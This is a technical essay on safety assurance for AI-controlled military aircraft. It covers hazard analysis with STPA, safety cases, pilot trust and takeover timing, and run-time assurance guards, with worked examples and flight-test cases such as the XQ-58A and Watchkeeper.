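1. Define what a pilot has to do in the task, with help from clearance officials, testers and the officers who qualify pilots.
2. Set an envelope within which the software may make its own choices. At the edge, it must revert to a known response.
3. Analyse the specification to check that it meets the requirements.
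4. Write a decision protocol that engineers can trace back to the specification.
5. Run limited simulations to reduce the risk of flight testing.
6. Design flight tests for a system that has no pilot to make its decisions.
7. Fly them, first in controlled conditions and then in realistic ones.
8. Report the results in full.

Costello applied the method to landing a helicopter at an unprepared site. Pilots check the size and slope of the site, the wind, the elevation, the escape route and the available power. He turned these checks into a formal specification and used a theorem prover, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to confirm properties such as that excessive wind always rules a site out. The proof doesn't show that the sensors will measure the wind or detect obstacles correctly.

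Flight data from the Autonomous Aerial Cargo Utility System, a naval research project, exposed that weakness. The helicopter completed its landings in controlled conditions, and once landed in a full brownout, when dust hides the ground, but it failed in situations its designers had not anticipated. On 12 December 2017 it flew closer to some trees than its safety pilot thought safe. It climbed clear of them at roughly the same place the next day. On 23 January 2018 it would have flown through trees if the safety pilot had not taken control, because the software's model of its surroundings was wrong.

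Costello and Adams describe an attempt to find a more tractable case. In June 2021 a two-day online summit brought together airworthiness officials from the US Navy, Air Force and Army, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, engineers from companies including Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and academics. They discussed a hypothetical uncrewed jet that refuels in flight with no human able to intervene. Conventional software uses satellite positioning to bring the jet to between 5 and 20 feet behind the drogue, the basket at the end of the tanker's hose. A neural network then locates the drogue in camera images, and the vehicle management system steers the jet's probe into it.

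A separate monitor keeps the jet out of a zone around the tanker and inside a "corridor of autonomy", a defined volume of air behind the tanker. The participants agreed that a permanent clearance depended on this corridor. Uncrewed jets had already refuelled in demonstrations, but only under interim clearances with extra precautions. The Pentagon's certifiers still need agreed criteria for learned functions, and developers still have to adapt their methods to cover training and training data.

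The corridor replaces much of a pilot's judgement with a geometric boundary. This suits refuelling because the monitor can locate the tanker without relying on the neural network. In the helicopter tests, however, the danger came from trees that the software had misplaced or missed, and a safety boundary based on the software's output would not have kept the helicopter away from them.

### What a checkride can predict

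During a checkride, an examiner watches a pilot perform a sample of flight tasks and infers competence in many others. The inference depends on what examiners know about people. A pilot who abandons a landing because a golf cart has driven into the field will almost certainly do the same for a cow. Testers drove a golf cart into one of the naval helicopter's landing zones to see whether it would abandon the approach. They could infer little from a correct response about how the helicopter would respond to a cow unless they knew which features of the cart had caused it to abandon the approach.

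*Managing Trustworthiness in Advanced Autonomous Systems* argues that watching an AI system may reveal its capabilities but not its limitations. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, also doubts that the usual sequence of tests is enough, because dependability rests on how the system interprets its surroundings and chooses between goals. The helicopter data support this. An examiner who had seen only the 13 December flight would have had no reason to fail the software for its handling of those trees, yet it nearly caused a crash within six weeks.

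A machine is in some respects easier to examine than a pilot. Testers can put the same software through thousands of simulated emergencies, including ones too dangerous to try with a person, and the results apply to every identical copy. But a software update may invalidate those results. The analogy with human pilots also understates how much commanders learn from watching a pilot for years before they trust her judgement. A checkride is therefore reasonable evidence of competence in the tasks it covers, but poor evidence of competence in unfamiliar conditions.

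### Calibrated trust

A person's trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Over-reliance means depending on the system where it isn't trustworthy, and under-reliance means refusing help that would have been sound. Costello's example of over-reliance is a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, in which neither the driver nor the car's automatic system braked. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air accident investigators, associates reluctance to use automation with a Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed seven US Marines and four Louisiana Guardsmen.

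The longest record of fighter pilots' trust concerns the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which pulls an F-16 up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to ASASI, development had begun by 1983, and pilots fiercely resisted the system while it was being developed. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that the Air Force introduced it in September 2014. By 2017 it had four confirmed saves.

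Researchers studied why attitudes had changed. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) found that test pilots' trust depended on few unnecessary activations, recoveries that resembled a pilot's own, and training that demonstrated reliability. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots about how they had formed their opinions and what stories they had heard. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) surveyed 142 F-16 pilots and found a strong relationship between how useful they considered the system and how they used it. Only about 12% had experienced an activation, so most were judging the system from training, reputation and uneventful flights.

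This history qualifies Tate's argument about building in trust. Good design clearly helped, but so did training and actual saves, which no developer could have supplied in advance. The history also provides little evidence about whether pilots would trust a learned agent to dogfight, because Auto-GCAS does one narrow job and intervenes rarely, so pilots do not have to supervise a long series of its decisions.

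Asking people how much they trust a system may not reveal how they will use it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US military aviators do several simulated flying tasks at once, with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. The aviators' stated trust did not predict how much they used the automation, but they were more likely to accept a prompt to use it when their workload was high. A sample of 17 could easily miss a modest effect, but the result fits an observation by Devitt, a researcher on autonomous systems, that people sometimes rely on services they don't trust. Evidence of calibration should therefore include records of behaviour as well as opinions.

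DARPA's *ACE* lists measuring, calibrating, increasing and predicting trust among the ACE programme's aims, although increasing trust can conflict with calibrating it. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded their physiological responses. Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, put nine pilots through nine live-flight scenarios. Each pilot managed a wider mission while monitoring an autonomous agent that was flying the dogfight. The researchers measured trust by how often pilots disengaged the agent, how they divided their gaze and how hard they were working. The researchers left the question of whether a given level of trust was appropriate for later work.

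Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested an aid that guides pilots' attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. During live combat manoeuvres, agents appeared to control the aircraft but did not. With the aid, pilots performed better, had a lower workload and trusted the autonomy more. Higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agent too little before. To find out, researchers would have to compare pilots' trust with the agent's record in similar situations, an approach proposed in a presentation published by NDIA, an American defence industry association.

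Calibrating trust is harder when one person supervises several aircraft, because distrust of one could spread to the rest. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports an experiment in which 13 fighter pilots monitored four simulated combat drones. A faulty drone increased the pilots' workload but didn't reduce their trust in the others. Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, cautioned that the finding needs replication. Continuing to trust the other drones would be a mistake if all four carried the same defective software.

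### Will a human take over in time?

A programme can simplify its safety case considerably by assuming that a human will take over if the software goes wrong. The assumption holds only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{respond}} \le t_{\text{available}}$$

where the last term on the left is the time the aircraft needs to respond. In a steady dive, the time available is roughly

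$$t_{\text{available}} = \frac{H - \dfrac{V^2(1-\cos\gamma)}{g(n-1)}}{V\sin\gamma}$$

where H is the height above the ground, V the speed, γ the dive angle, g the acceleration due to gravity and n the load factor in the pull-up. The fraction subtracted from H is the height the jet uses in levelling off.

Suppose an agent chasing an opponent is in a 60-degree dive at 600 feet per second and fails to pull up at 3,000 feet. A 5 g recovery takes about 1,400 feet, and the jet loses 520 feet of altitude per second, which leaves 3.1 seconds to start the recovery. The times below, in seconds, are illustrative assumptions.

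| Step | Pilot watching the dive | Pilot busy with another task | Operator on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Decide to take over | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Move the controls or send a command | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Aircraft reaches 5 g | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

Only the watching pilot succeeds, with a tenth of a second to spare. If the error happened at 5,000 feet, 6.9 seconds would be available, which is enough for the busy pilot but not quite enough for the operator on the ground.

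Even the figure for a watching pilot may be optimistic. A bad dive looks like a good one until the aircraft fails to pull up, so part of the 3.1 seconds may pass before the pilot can notice a problem. A pilot who takes over early to compensate will interrupt many sound manoeuvres. The pilot may also not be watching, because under the ACE concept the agent flies the dogfight so that the pilot can attend to something else. Tate argues that a self-driving car cannot be trustworthy if it sometimes needs its driver to act suddenly after hours of boredom, because people are bad at monitoring a task they take no part in.

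Costello reports that the Navy normally bars pilots from automatic carrier landings until they have completed a deployment of at least six months, because a new pilot may not recognise an unsafe approach. If software does most of the flying, future pilots may have fewer chances to gain that experience.

Safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the X-62A's dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. This is encouraging evidence about the agents, but it doesn't show that the pilots would have intervened quickly enough if needed. The naval helicopter's safety pilot did intervene in time, but he was in a slower aircraft and his job was to watch for such errors.

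Trials in which testers introduce faults without warning while pilots do their normal work would give good evidence for a takeover claim. The slow responses matter more than the average. If half the pilots recovered control within 2.5 seconds but one in ten took more than 4, at least one takeover in ten would fail in the dive from 3,000 feet. A programme with such results could forbid steep dives at low altitude, or it could stop relying on the pilot and install an automatic protection such as Auto-GCAS, which pulls up without waiting for the pilot to notice.

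## Finding the hazards and writing the safety requirements

A programme can forbid steep dives, or protect the aircraft against them, only if someone has identified them as a hazard. Denney and Pai's case for the unmanned helicopter assumes that its list of hazards is complete. If a hazard is missing, the diagram shows no gap, and every branch can have excellent evidence while the aircraft remains exposed to that hazard.

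### Hazards without failures

Hazards in which nothing breaks are the easiest to overlook. On 16 October 2014, a civilian crew was landing a Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone, at West Wales Airport. FlightGlobal reports that the crew doubted the laser altimeter would work properly over a wet runway and selected an override that disabled every automatic abort. In turbulence, the flight computer then registered a touchdown while the drone was still in the air. The computer pitched the aircraft into the ground, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*.

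The Watchkeeper has no switch to detect touchdown because the company expected rough landing strips to break one. Software infers touchdown from altitude and acceleration instead, as The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) explains. International Business Times UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch* quotes the inquiry's finding that the computer had worked "as designed but not as intended".

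Safety engineers have traditionally looked for hazards by looking for failures. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they take each part and work out what happens if it breaks. In a fault tree, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a crash requires two altimeters to fail on the same flight. If each fails once in 10,000 flights and the failures are independent, the tree gives one crash in 100 million flights. The tree leaves out crashes caused by a badly designed rule that uses readings from two working altimeters, unless an engineer thinks of that case and adds it.

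### STPA, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, whether or not a part has failed. *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test* (McCafferty and Bumgardner, 2024) describes the use of STPA on a remotely piloted model of an Airbus A320 with six electric propellers.

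The analysts begin by listing losses, which are outcomes the people involved will not accept. The A320 team listed injury, damage to the aircraft, damage to infrastructure, and a failed mission or lost data. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, such as the aircraft being out of control. If a proposed hazard leads to none of the listed losses, either it is not a hazard or the analysts have forgotten a loss. They then turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the aircraft must remain in controlled flight".

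Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, who or what receives them, and what information comes back. It includes people as well as software. For each command, they look for situations in which it would be unsafe in any of four ways. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, by Bowers and Thomas, uses the example of an uncrewed jet whose software can abort a landing, a command known as a waveoff. The fuel entry in the table comes from that paper, and the other entries are illustrations.

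| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for a waveoff |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The software keeps descending towards a vehicle on the runway |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The software aborts with too little fuel for another approach |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The software aborts too late to clear the vehicle |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software ends the climb before the jet has cleared the trees |

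Finally, the analysts write causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might give the unsafe command. Usually its decision rule or its understanding of the situation is wrong, and in the fuel example both are. The software has no measurement of the wind at the runway, because the designers thought it was redundant. Instead, it estimates the crosswind while the jet is still high up, using the jet's sideslip (the angle between its nose and the oncoming air). If the estimate is too high, its rule is to abort immediately, however little fuel remains.

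A remote operator could order the jet to land anyway, but has no reason to. The operator sees that fuel is low, receives a report that the crosswind on the ground is acceptable, and gets a confirmation that the software issued without accounting for crosswind. The jet then aborts the landing without warning or explanation. The operator requests another landing, and the software aborts again for the same reason. The jet runs out of fuel even though every sensor, computer and radio link has worked.

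Designers could address these causes by measuring the wind at the runway, delaying the decision until the jet is lower, ranking low fuel above crosswind, and telling the operator why the software is about to abort. A fault tree for the same jet would more likely have led them to add a second sideslip sensor, which would not have helped because it would have given the same reading as the first.

The A320 team examined 33 commands and found 73 unsafe control actions. It did not estimate probabilities, because STPA's developers think such estimates give a false sense of precision about future events. The omission matters less for software, where MIL-STD-882E does not use likelihood either.

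The best evidence that STPA finds hazards other methods miss comes from an American-led evaluation with European and Brazilian regulators, NASA and the UN's civil aviation agency. In *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) report that participants applied STPA to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. The participants found flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked, and the organisers compared the results with operational problems unknown to both groups.

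Most participants also believed that STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 Max more reliably than current practice. This is weaker evidence, because they already knew what had gone wrong. The evaluation is also limited because Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, the conclusions come largely from participant surveys, and nobody tried the method on a full certification project. It makes a good case for adding STPA to failure analysis, but not for replacing failure analysis with STPA.

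### The XQ-58A and its three layers

Bowers belonged to the 40th Flight Test Squadron, which used STPA before agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulation first flew the XQ-58A. On 25 July 2023 the agents flew the jet for part of a three-hour sortie over the Eglin range in Florida, commanding load factor, roll rate and throttle. Separate programmes had developed the jet and the agents before the two were integrated.

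The squadron had three layers of protection:

- **Aircraft mechanisms.** The jet's own computer clipped each of the agent's commands to a permitted range, and disabled the agent if the jet exceeded its speed or altitude limits.
- **Autonomy mechanisms.** Developers had trained the agents to stay within limits, and an agent would also disable itself if it exceeded them.
- **Test procedures.** The remote pilot could disable the agent at any time and had to do so if the jet passed an abort limit. The team's briefing covered unsafe things the agent might do.

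The analysts met three times. They spent four days on training and on the aircraft alone, five on further training and the aircraft with its AI, and two on the AI in more detail. They assumed that the network could do anything at any time, rather than trying to predict its mistakes, and looked for situations the three layers could not handle.

The command limiters checked each command separately, so they could not stop an unsafe combination. Many aircraft, for example, tolerate less load factor while rolling than in a straight pull-up, so a permitted roll rate and a permitted load factor can together overstress the wing. The limiters also did not take earlier commands into account. An agent could have rolled left and right in growing swings, with every command inside its range, until the jet was out of control. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres rather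 than unsafe command values.

The automatic disable function had a different weakness, since the team could not easily change its speed and altitude limits. To test it, they would have had to fly the jet at the real limits. An adjustable floor would have let them test it at a safe height, as the X-62A team did with a floor of 18,700 feet.

The analysts also found that the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the mode could be on when the agent was not in control. A pilot who has to work out whether the agent is flying will take longer to notice an error. The A320 team found almost the same flaw in a light that showed whether the guidance computer was healthy but not whether it was in command. Since the two aircraft have little else in common, designers of remotely supervised aircraft should probably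 check for this fault routinely.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* states that the July flight "proved out a multi-layer safety framework". Bowers and Thomas, however, call the three layers effective but imperfect, and conclude that the aircraft's mechanisms would not prevent all the likely problems. The design was fixed by then, so the team mostly had to compensate with procedures, which Bowers and Thomas describe as heavy-handed. They recommend using STPA while engineers can still change the design.

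### Have Leash: requirements before the aircraft exists

Hobbs and colleagues did this for Have Leash, their hypothetical test of a neural-network wingman. Their control structure has a ground station, a lead aircraft, other traffic and the wingman. Inside the wingman, they traced 17 signals between the network, a run-time assurance filter, a separate monitor of the flight envelope, the crew and the airframe. For each signal they analysed, they identified unsafe control actions and causes, and wrote requirements.

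| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network commands a turn too close to the lead | Its training ignored the safety limits | Penalise violations in training, or train with a filter in place |
| The filter sends an unsafe speed | It uses feet per second and the receiver expects knots | Use the units and format the receiver expects |
| The filter's correction arrives late | The calculation overruns | Finish within a set part of each computing cycle |
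| The filter sends no correction | The crew switches it back on when the jet is already too close | Check the separation first and warn the crew |

The mismatch of units could also cause an accident without any part failing. A command for 500 feet per second (about 296 knots) would become a command for 500 knots. The separation check closes the same kind of gap that the defeater exposed in the altitude-floor tree, but here the analysts found the gap before anyone built the system.

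Many of the requirements rely on the safety pilot. The filter does not account for the lead aircraft's jet wash, for instance, so the pilot has to watch for it. If a sensor gives the wrong position, the pilot is supposed to notice by looking out of the window. An uncrewed combat aircraft would have no pilot on board to meet either requirement, so its designers would need other protections.

Some requirements are also worded too loosely to test. One calls for "reasonable tolerance for small delays" in position reports, and another calls for the filter to intervene only when necessary. Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as early research and leave designers to set acceptable rates for missed and unnecessary interventions.

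### From scenarios to claims

A safety case needs an argument as well as a list of requirements. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022) sets out a University of York process for building that argument, with reusable patterns in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

Finding the hazards begins with defining the operating context, which covers what the system may do by itself, the domain in which it may do it, and the scenarios it will meet there. A domain model with too little detail can hide hazards. For example, an office robot that navigates by laser may not detect a glass wall, so a model that lists only "walls" will not show the danger. A model for a helicopter that lists only "obstacles" could hide power lines in the same way.

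Analysts then go through each scenario and mark the points at which the system makes a decision. At each point they compare the real situation, the system's estimate of it and the available options. Applied to the jet in the landing example, with fuel for only one approach, part of the analysis looks like this:

| Actual crosswind | Software's estimate | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Acceptable | Land | Safe |
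| Acceptable | Too high | Abort | Fuel runs out |
| Too high | Acceptable | Land | Jet may leave the runway |
| Too high | Too high | Abort | Fuel runs out |

In the last row, the jet is lost even though the estimate is right and the software follows its rule. The mistake was to begin the approach without enough fuel to abandon it, and better sensors would not prevent that.

A hazardous scenario in SACE combines what the system is doing, the relevant state of the world and the decision, for example "on approach, with fuel for one attempt, the software aborts". It excludes the software's wrong estimate, which is only one possible cause. Each scenario has a corresponding claim that its risk is sufficiently low if the system meets its safety requirements. Further claims state that engineers have correctly translated each requirement into subsystem requirements, and that the system remains safe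 if it leaves its operating context.

A safety case needs to argue that its list of scenarios is complete. Denney and Pai assumed this, but Hawkins and colleagues make it a claim and support it with analyses of the system's decisions and its interactions with its surroundings, plus a check such as an independent review or simulation. A reviewer can challenge this evidence more easily than a bare assumption. Their process, SACE, covers a single autonomous system, so a case for several uncrewed jets in formation would need more than it provides.

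### From one hazard to a test

The fuel hazard shows how much work it takes to write a testable requirement. "The jet shall not run out of fuel" gives testers nothing to measure until the fuel is gone. "The software shall not abort when fuel is low" is closer, but it does not define "low", and it would make the jet land even if a vehicle is in the way.

Suppose another approach takes 9 minutes, the engine burns 20 pounds of fuel a minute, and the gauge may read up to 30 pounds too high. The lowest safe reading for an abort is then

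$$F_{\min} = 9 \times 20 + 30 = 210 \text{ pounds}$$

SACE recommends fixed sentence patterns for requirements, in which "while" introduces a state and "if" introduces an unwanted event. The requirement might then read: "While the gauge reads less than 210 pounds, if crosswind is the only reason to abort, the landing software shall continue the approach and show the operator its crosswind estimate within one second."

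Testers can set the simulated gauge to 209 and then 211 pounds, raise the crosswind just above the limit, and see whether the software's decision changes. They can put a vehicle on the runway to confirm that the jet still aborts. They should also vary the wind during the descent and feed the software false sideslip readings.

The requirement allows a landing in a dangerous crosswind because running out of fuel is worse. A second requirement should make that choice rare: "If the gauge reads less than 210 pounds plus the fuel for one approach, the software shall not begin an approach until it has received a runway crosswind measurement within limits." This creates a new hazard, because a jet that never receives the measurement will circle until it runs out of fuel. The analysts have to go back to the control structure and decide who resolves that, and by when.

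### Can anyone show that the list is complete?

Unlike a brainstorming session, STPA lets a reviewer check whether the team skipped any combination of command and error. The A320 team had 33 commands and four kinds of error, which gave it 132 combinations to consider. But this check covers only commands in the diagram, and the team left out many commands inside the aircraft, partly for lack of time. It also dropped unsafe actions that required an earlier mistake, such as a failure to power up the guidance computer before giving it control. That kept the list manageable, but accidents often combine mistakes. At West Wales Airport the crew's override and the false touchdown occurred together, and a team with the same rule might have dropped the override.

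The result also depends on who does the analysis. Thomas and Van Houdt warn that success is limited without training and an experienced leader. To estimate how many hazards have been missed, two teams could work separately and compare their lists. If one finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists, they have found 46 in total. A standard estimate of the number that exist is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50, so about four would still be missing. This assumes that the teams' oversights are independent. Engineers with the same training tend to miss the same things, so the real total is probably higher.

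Hawkins and colleagues concede that nobody can list every scenario in a complex, open environment. The same problem arose in a much narrower form in the Watchkeeper inquiries. The Defence Safety Authority (2016) investigated a second crash, at Boscombe Down on 2 November 2015. According to The Register, the inquiry panel considered that flying with the flawed landing logic carried an undefined risk unless someone could show that no other conditions would cause a false touchdown. An analyst using STPA would easily find the unsafe action, lowering the nose before the wheels are on the ground, but would have no clear point at which to stop searching for combinations of wind, runway and sensor error that could lead to it.

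Engineers can sometimes avoid searching for every cause of an unsafe action by blocking the action itself. If the computer could lower the nose only after a wheel switch had confirmed touchdown, most causes of a false estimate would no longer matter, although the switch could also break. The XQ-58A team similarly assumed that the network might do anything, so nobody had to list its possible mistakes. The team still had to list weaknesses in the protective layers, and all three of its findings were of that kind.

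## Run-time assurance: limiting a controller that cannot be verified

Run-time assurance puts a simple guard between the learned controller and the aircraft that replaces or corrects unsafe commands. If engineers can prove that the guard works for any command the controller sends, they have much less to prove about the controller.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain why run-time assurance suits neural networks. The safety proof doesn't get harder as the controller gets more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the controller, for example by retraining the network.

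Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*, wrote the idea out as an outline assurance case for cheap autopilots in light aircraft. The autopilot alone lacks the evidence that its risk calls for, but the autopilot and a certified guard together have enough. The case has four arguments:

1. A qualified pilot is responsible for the aircraft.
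2. Only the pilot can engage the autopilot, and the pilot can disengage it at any time.
3. The guard stops the autopilot from operating where the aircraft might be uncontrollable.
4. The guard disconnects the autopilot early enough for the pilot to recover.

The fourth argument requires evidence that the pilot has time to react, but there may not be enough time in a steep dive. An uncrewed jet has no pilot on board, so it needs an automatic backup controller instead.

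This approach moves the burden of proof to a smaller program without lowering the standard. Hook and colleagues require the monitor, the switch and the backup controller to meet the highest level of rigour that the whole system needs. They also want some evidence that the autopilot itself is capable. Hobbs and colleagues agree that a guard is no substitute for such evidence, and they advise against adding one where an ordinary controller could do the job, because it adds parts that can fail and places for an attacker to get in.

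### Switching to a backup controller

The older design, called Simplex, switches from one controller to another. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper on control systems and credit the computer scientist Lui Sha with bringing the design into aerospace in 2001. In 2017, the standards body ASTM International based a standard for drones on the same idea. The current version is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), usually known as F3269.

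| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function (here, the neural network) | Sensor data | A proposed command |
| Input manager | Sensor data, some of it unverified | Data it has checked for consistency |
| Safety monitor | Checked data and, in some designs, the proposed command | A choice of controller |
| Recovery function (the backup controller) | Checked data | A safe command |
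| Switch | Both commands and the monitor's choice | One command to the aircraft |

The guard has to cover the network's whole operating domain. As Nagarajan and colleagues explain, every point in that domain must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. For example, if the backup turn works only above 250 knots, the designers have to add another backup for lower speeds or restrict the network to speeds above 250 knots.

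The monitor must act before the aircraft reaches a limit. The 2017 edition of the standard adds up the delays: the time to collect and check sensor data, the time for the monitor and switch to act, the time for the backup to start manoeuvring, and the time to complete the manoeuvre. Designers set the monitor's threshold far enough inside the limit to allow for the total, and may add a buffer.

Designers also have to decide when the network gets control back. If the monitor returns control as soon as the aircraft is inside the threshold, and the network keeps issuing the same bad command, control can switch back and forth between the network and the backup. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter, and it can wear out actuators. To prevent it, designers can keep the backup in control until the danger has passed, or never return control. In a German cargo drone project that Nagarajan and colleagues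 describe, the guard ends the flight if the drone crosses its boundary, so that it can't reach a populated area.

### Could the aircraft still recover?

A diving jet can be above its minimum altitude but already unable to avoid dropping below it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that violates no limit now. The safe set contains only those from which a particular controller can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on.

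The safe set is invariant, which means that an aircraft that starts inside the set will stay there under that controller. A guard therefore has to keep the aircraft inside the safe set, not just inside the constraint set.

For simple motion, engineers can write the boundary of the safe set as a formula. For a manoeuvring jet this is usually too hard, so the guard runs a backup-trajectory test many times a second instead:

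1. Predict where the aircraft will be one step from now if it obeys the proposed command.
2. From that point, simulate the backup manoeuvre.
3. Check that the simulated aircraft stays within every limit.
4. Check that it finishes in a condition the backup controller can hold, such as a level turn.
5. If it passes both checks, send the proposed command. Otherwise, start the backup.

The fourth step matters because a simulation covers only a few seconds. A jet that is above the floor after ten seconds might be about to stall, whereas a jet in a steady level turn can stay above the floor until it runs low on fuel. Longer simulations let the guard approve more manoeuvres, but prediction errors grow with time. The computer also checks only a finite number of points along the path, so designers need closely spaced points or a margin to rule out a brief violation between checks.

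### A floor with the wrong aircraft above it

Suppose a jet is descending at 100 metres per second towards an altitude floor. The guard and the controls take 0.5 seconds to respond, after which the jet pulls up with a constant net upward acceleration of 39.2 m/s². That is four times gravity, or roughly a 5 g pull less the 1 g needed to support the aircraft's weight. The height it needs to stop descending is

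$$d = w\tau + \frac{w^2}{2a} = 100 \times 0.5 + \frac{100^2}{2 \times 39.2} = 50 + 128 = 178 \text{ m}$$

where w is the rate of descent, τ the delay and a the net upward acceleration.

In this example, the guard runs its test every tenth of a second. At 190 metres above the floor, the network commands the jet to keep descending. One step later the jet would be at 180 metres, still high enough to recover, so the guard lets the command through. At 180 metres the network repeats the command. The next step would take the jet to 170 metres, which is too low, so the guard starts the backup. The jet levels off about 2 metres above the floor.

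Now suppose the jet is carrying heavy stores and weighs 25% more than it does in the guard's model. The same lift produces a 4 g pull, and the net acceleration falls to 29.4 m/s².

| Net upward acceleration | Height lost during the delay | Height lost in the pull-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.2 m/s² | 50 m | 128 m | 178 m |
| 29.4 m/s² | 50 m | 170 m | 220 m |

The guard again starts the recovery at 180 metres. The jet passes through the floor while still descending at almost 50 metres per second, and bottoms out 40 metres below it. The proof is sound and the code has no errors, but both are based on a lighter aircraft.

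Designers could base the guard on the heaviest permitted aircraft, so that it always acts by 220 metres. A light jet would then lose 42 metres of usable height. More generally, Hobbs and colleagues describe guards that predict a range of outcomes, allowing for gusts and modelling errors, and approve a command only if the aircraft stays safe in all of them. This restores the guarantee only if the range is wide enough, which engineers have to establish by measuring the real aircraft.

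### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A switch either accepts a command or discards it. A filter changes the command only as much as safety requires, and many filters use a control barrier function to work out how much that is. For the altitude floor, leaving out the delay, a suitable function is

$$h = z - \frac{w^2}{2a}$$

where z is the height above the floor. The value of h is the height that would remain after an immediate full pull-up. The aircraft is recoverable as long as h is not negative.

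The barrier condition limits how quickly this margin may shrink:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

If α is 0.5 per second, a margin of 100 metres may shrink by at most 50 metres per second, a margin of 10 metres by at most 5, and a margin of zero not at all. The margin can therefore approach zero but never fall below it, which makes the safe set invariant.

The filter has to turn this into a rule about commands. If u is the net upward acceleration, the margin changes at the rate −w(1 − u/a). Putting that into the barrier condition gives

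$$u \ge a\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{w}\right)$$

For the light jet descending at 100 metres per second, the rule gives these values:

| Margin | Least upward acceleration |
|---|---|
| 200 m | 0 |
| 100 m | 19.6 m/s² |
| 50 m | 29.4 m/s² |
| 0 | 39.2 m/s² |

With a margin of 100 metres, the filter raises a command for 10 m/s² to 19.6 m/s² and leaves a command for 25 m/s² unchanged. When there are several controls and limits, the computer finds the closest permitted command by solving a small optimisation problem at each step.

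Height above the floor alone would not work as the barrier function, because pulling up changes the rate of descent first and the height only afterwards. The function must also account for the aircraft's physical limits. The rule above never commands more than 39.2 m/s², because h includes that limit. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, designed filters that kept a simulated aircraft away from other traffic and closed airspace at the same time. Their method assumes unlimited control inputs, and they warn that simply clipping the filter's commands to the real limits would lose the formal guarantee.

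### How much a guard reduces the risk

Engineers who design industrial protection systems often estimate risk by multiplying how often the system has to act by the chance that it fails when it does. For a guarded controller, the estimate is

$$R = rp + c$$

where r is the number of unsafe commands per flying hour, p is the guard's probability of failure on demand, and c is the rate of accidents from faults that mislead the controller and the guard together. The figures here are illustrative.

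| Case | Unsafe commands per hour | Guard failures per demand | Accidents from shared faults per hour | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good controller | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Poor controller | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Good controller, shared altimeter | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 91,000 |

The poor controller makes the aircraft a hundred times more dangerous, although the guard and its proof are the same. The team that retrains its network every week can keep the proof, but it has to measure the rate of unsafe commands again because the risk may have changed.

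In the last case, a false altitude reading makes the network command a descent and also indicates to the guard that plenty of height remains. A better guard would hardly help, because the aircraft would still crash once in 100,000 hours even if p were zero. A separate source of altitude would help much more, provided that the same fault could not affect both sources.

The multiplication also assumes that p is the same for every kind of unsafe command. A guard tested against tired or disoriented human pilots might fail more often against a neural network that flies inverted and changes its commands many times a second. Engineers should therefore measure p with the kinds of commands the network produces.

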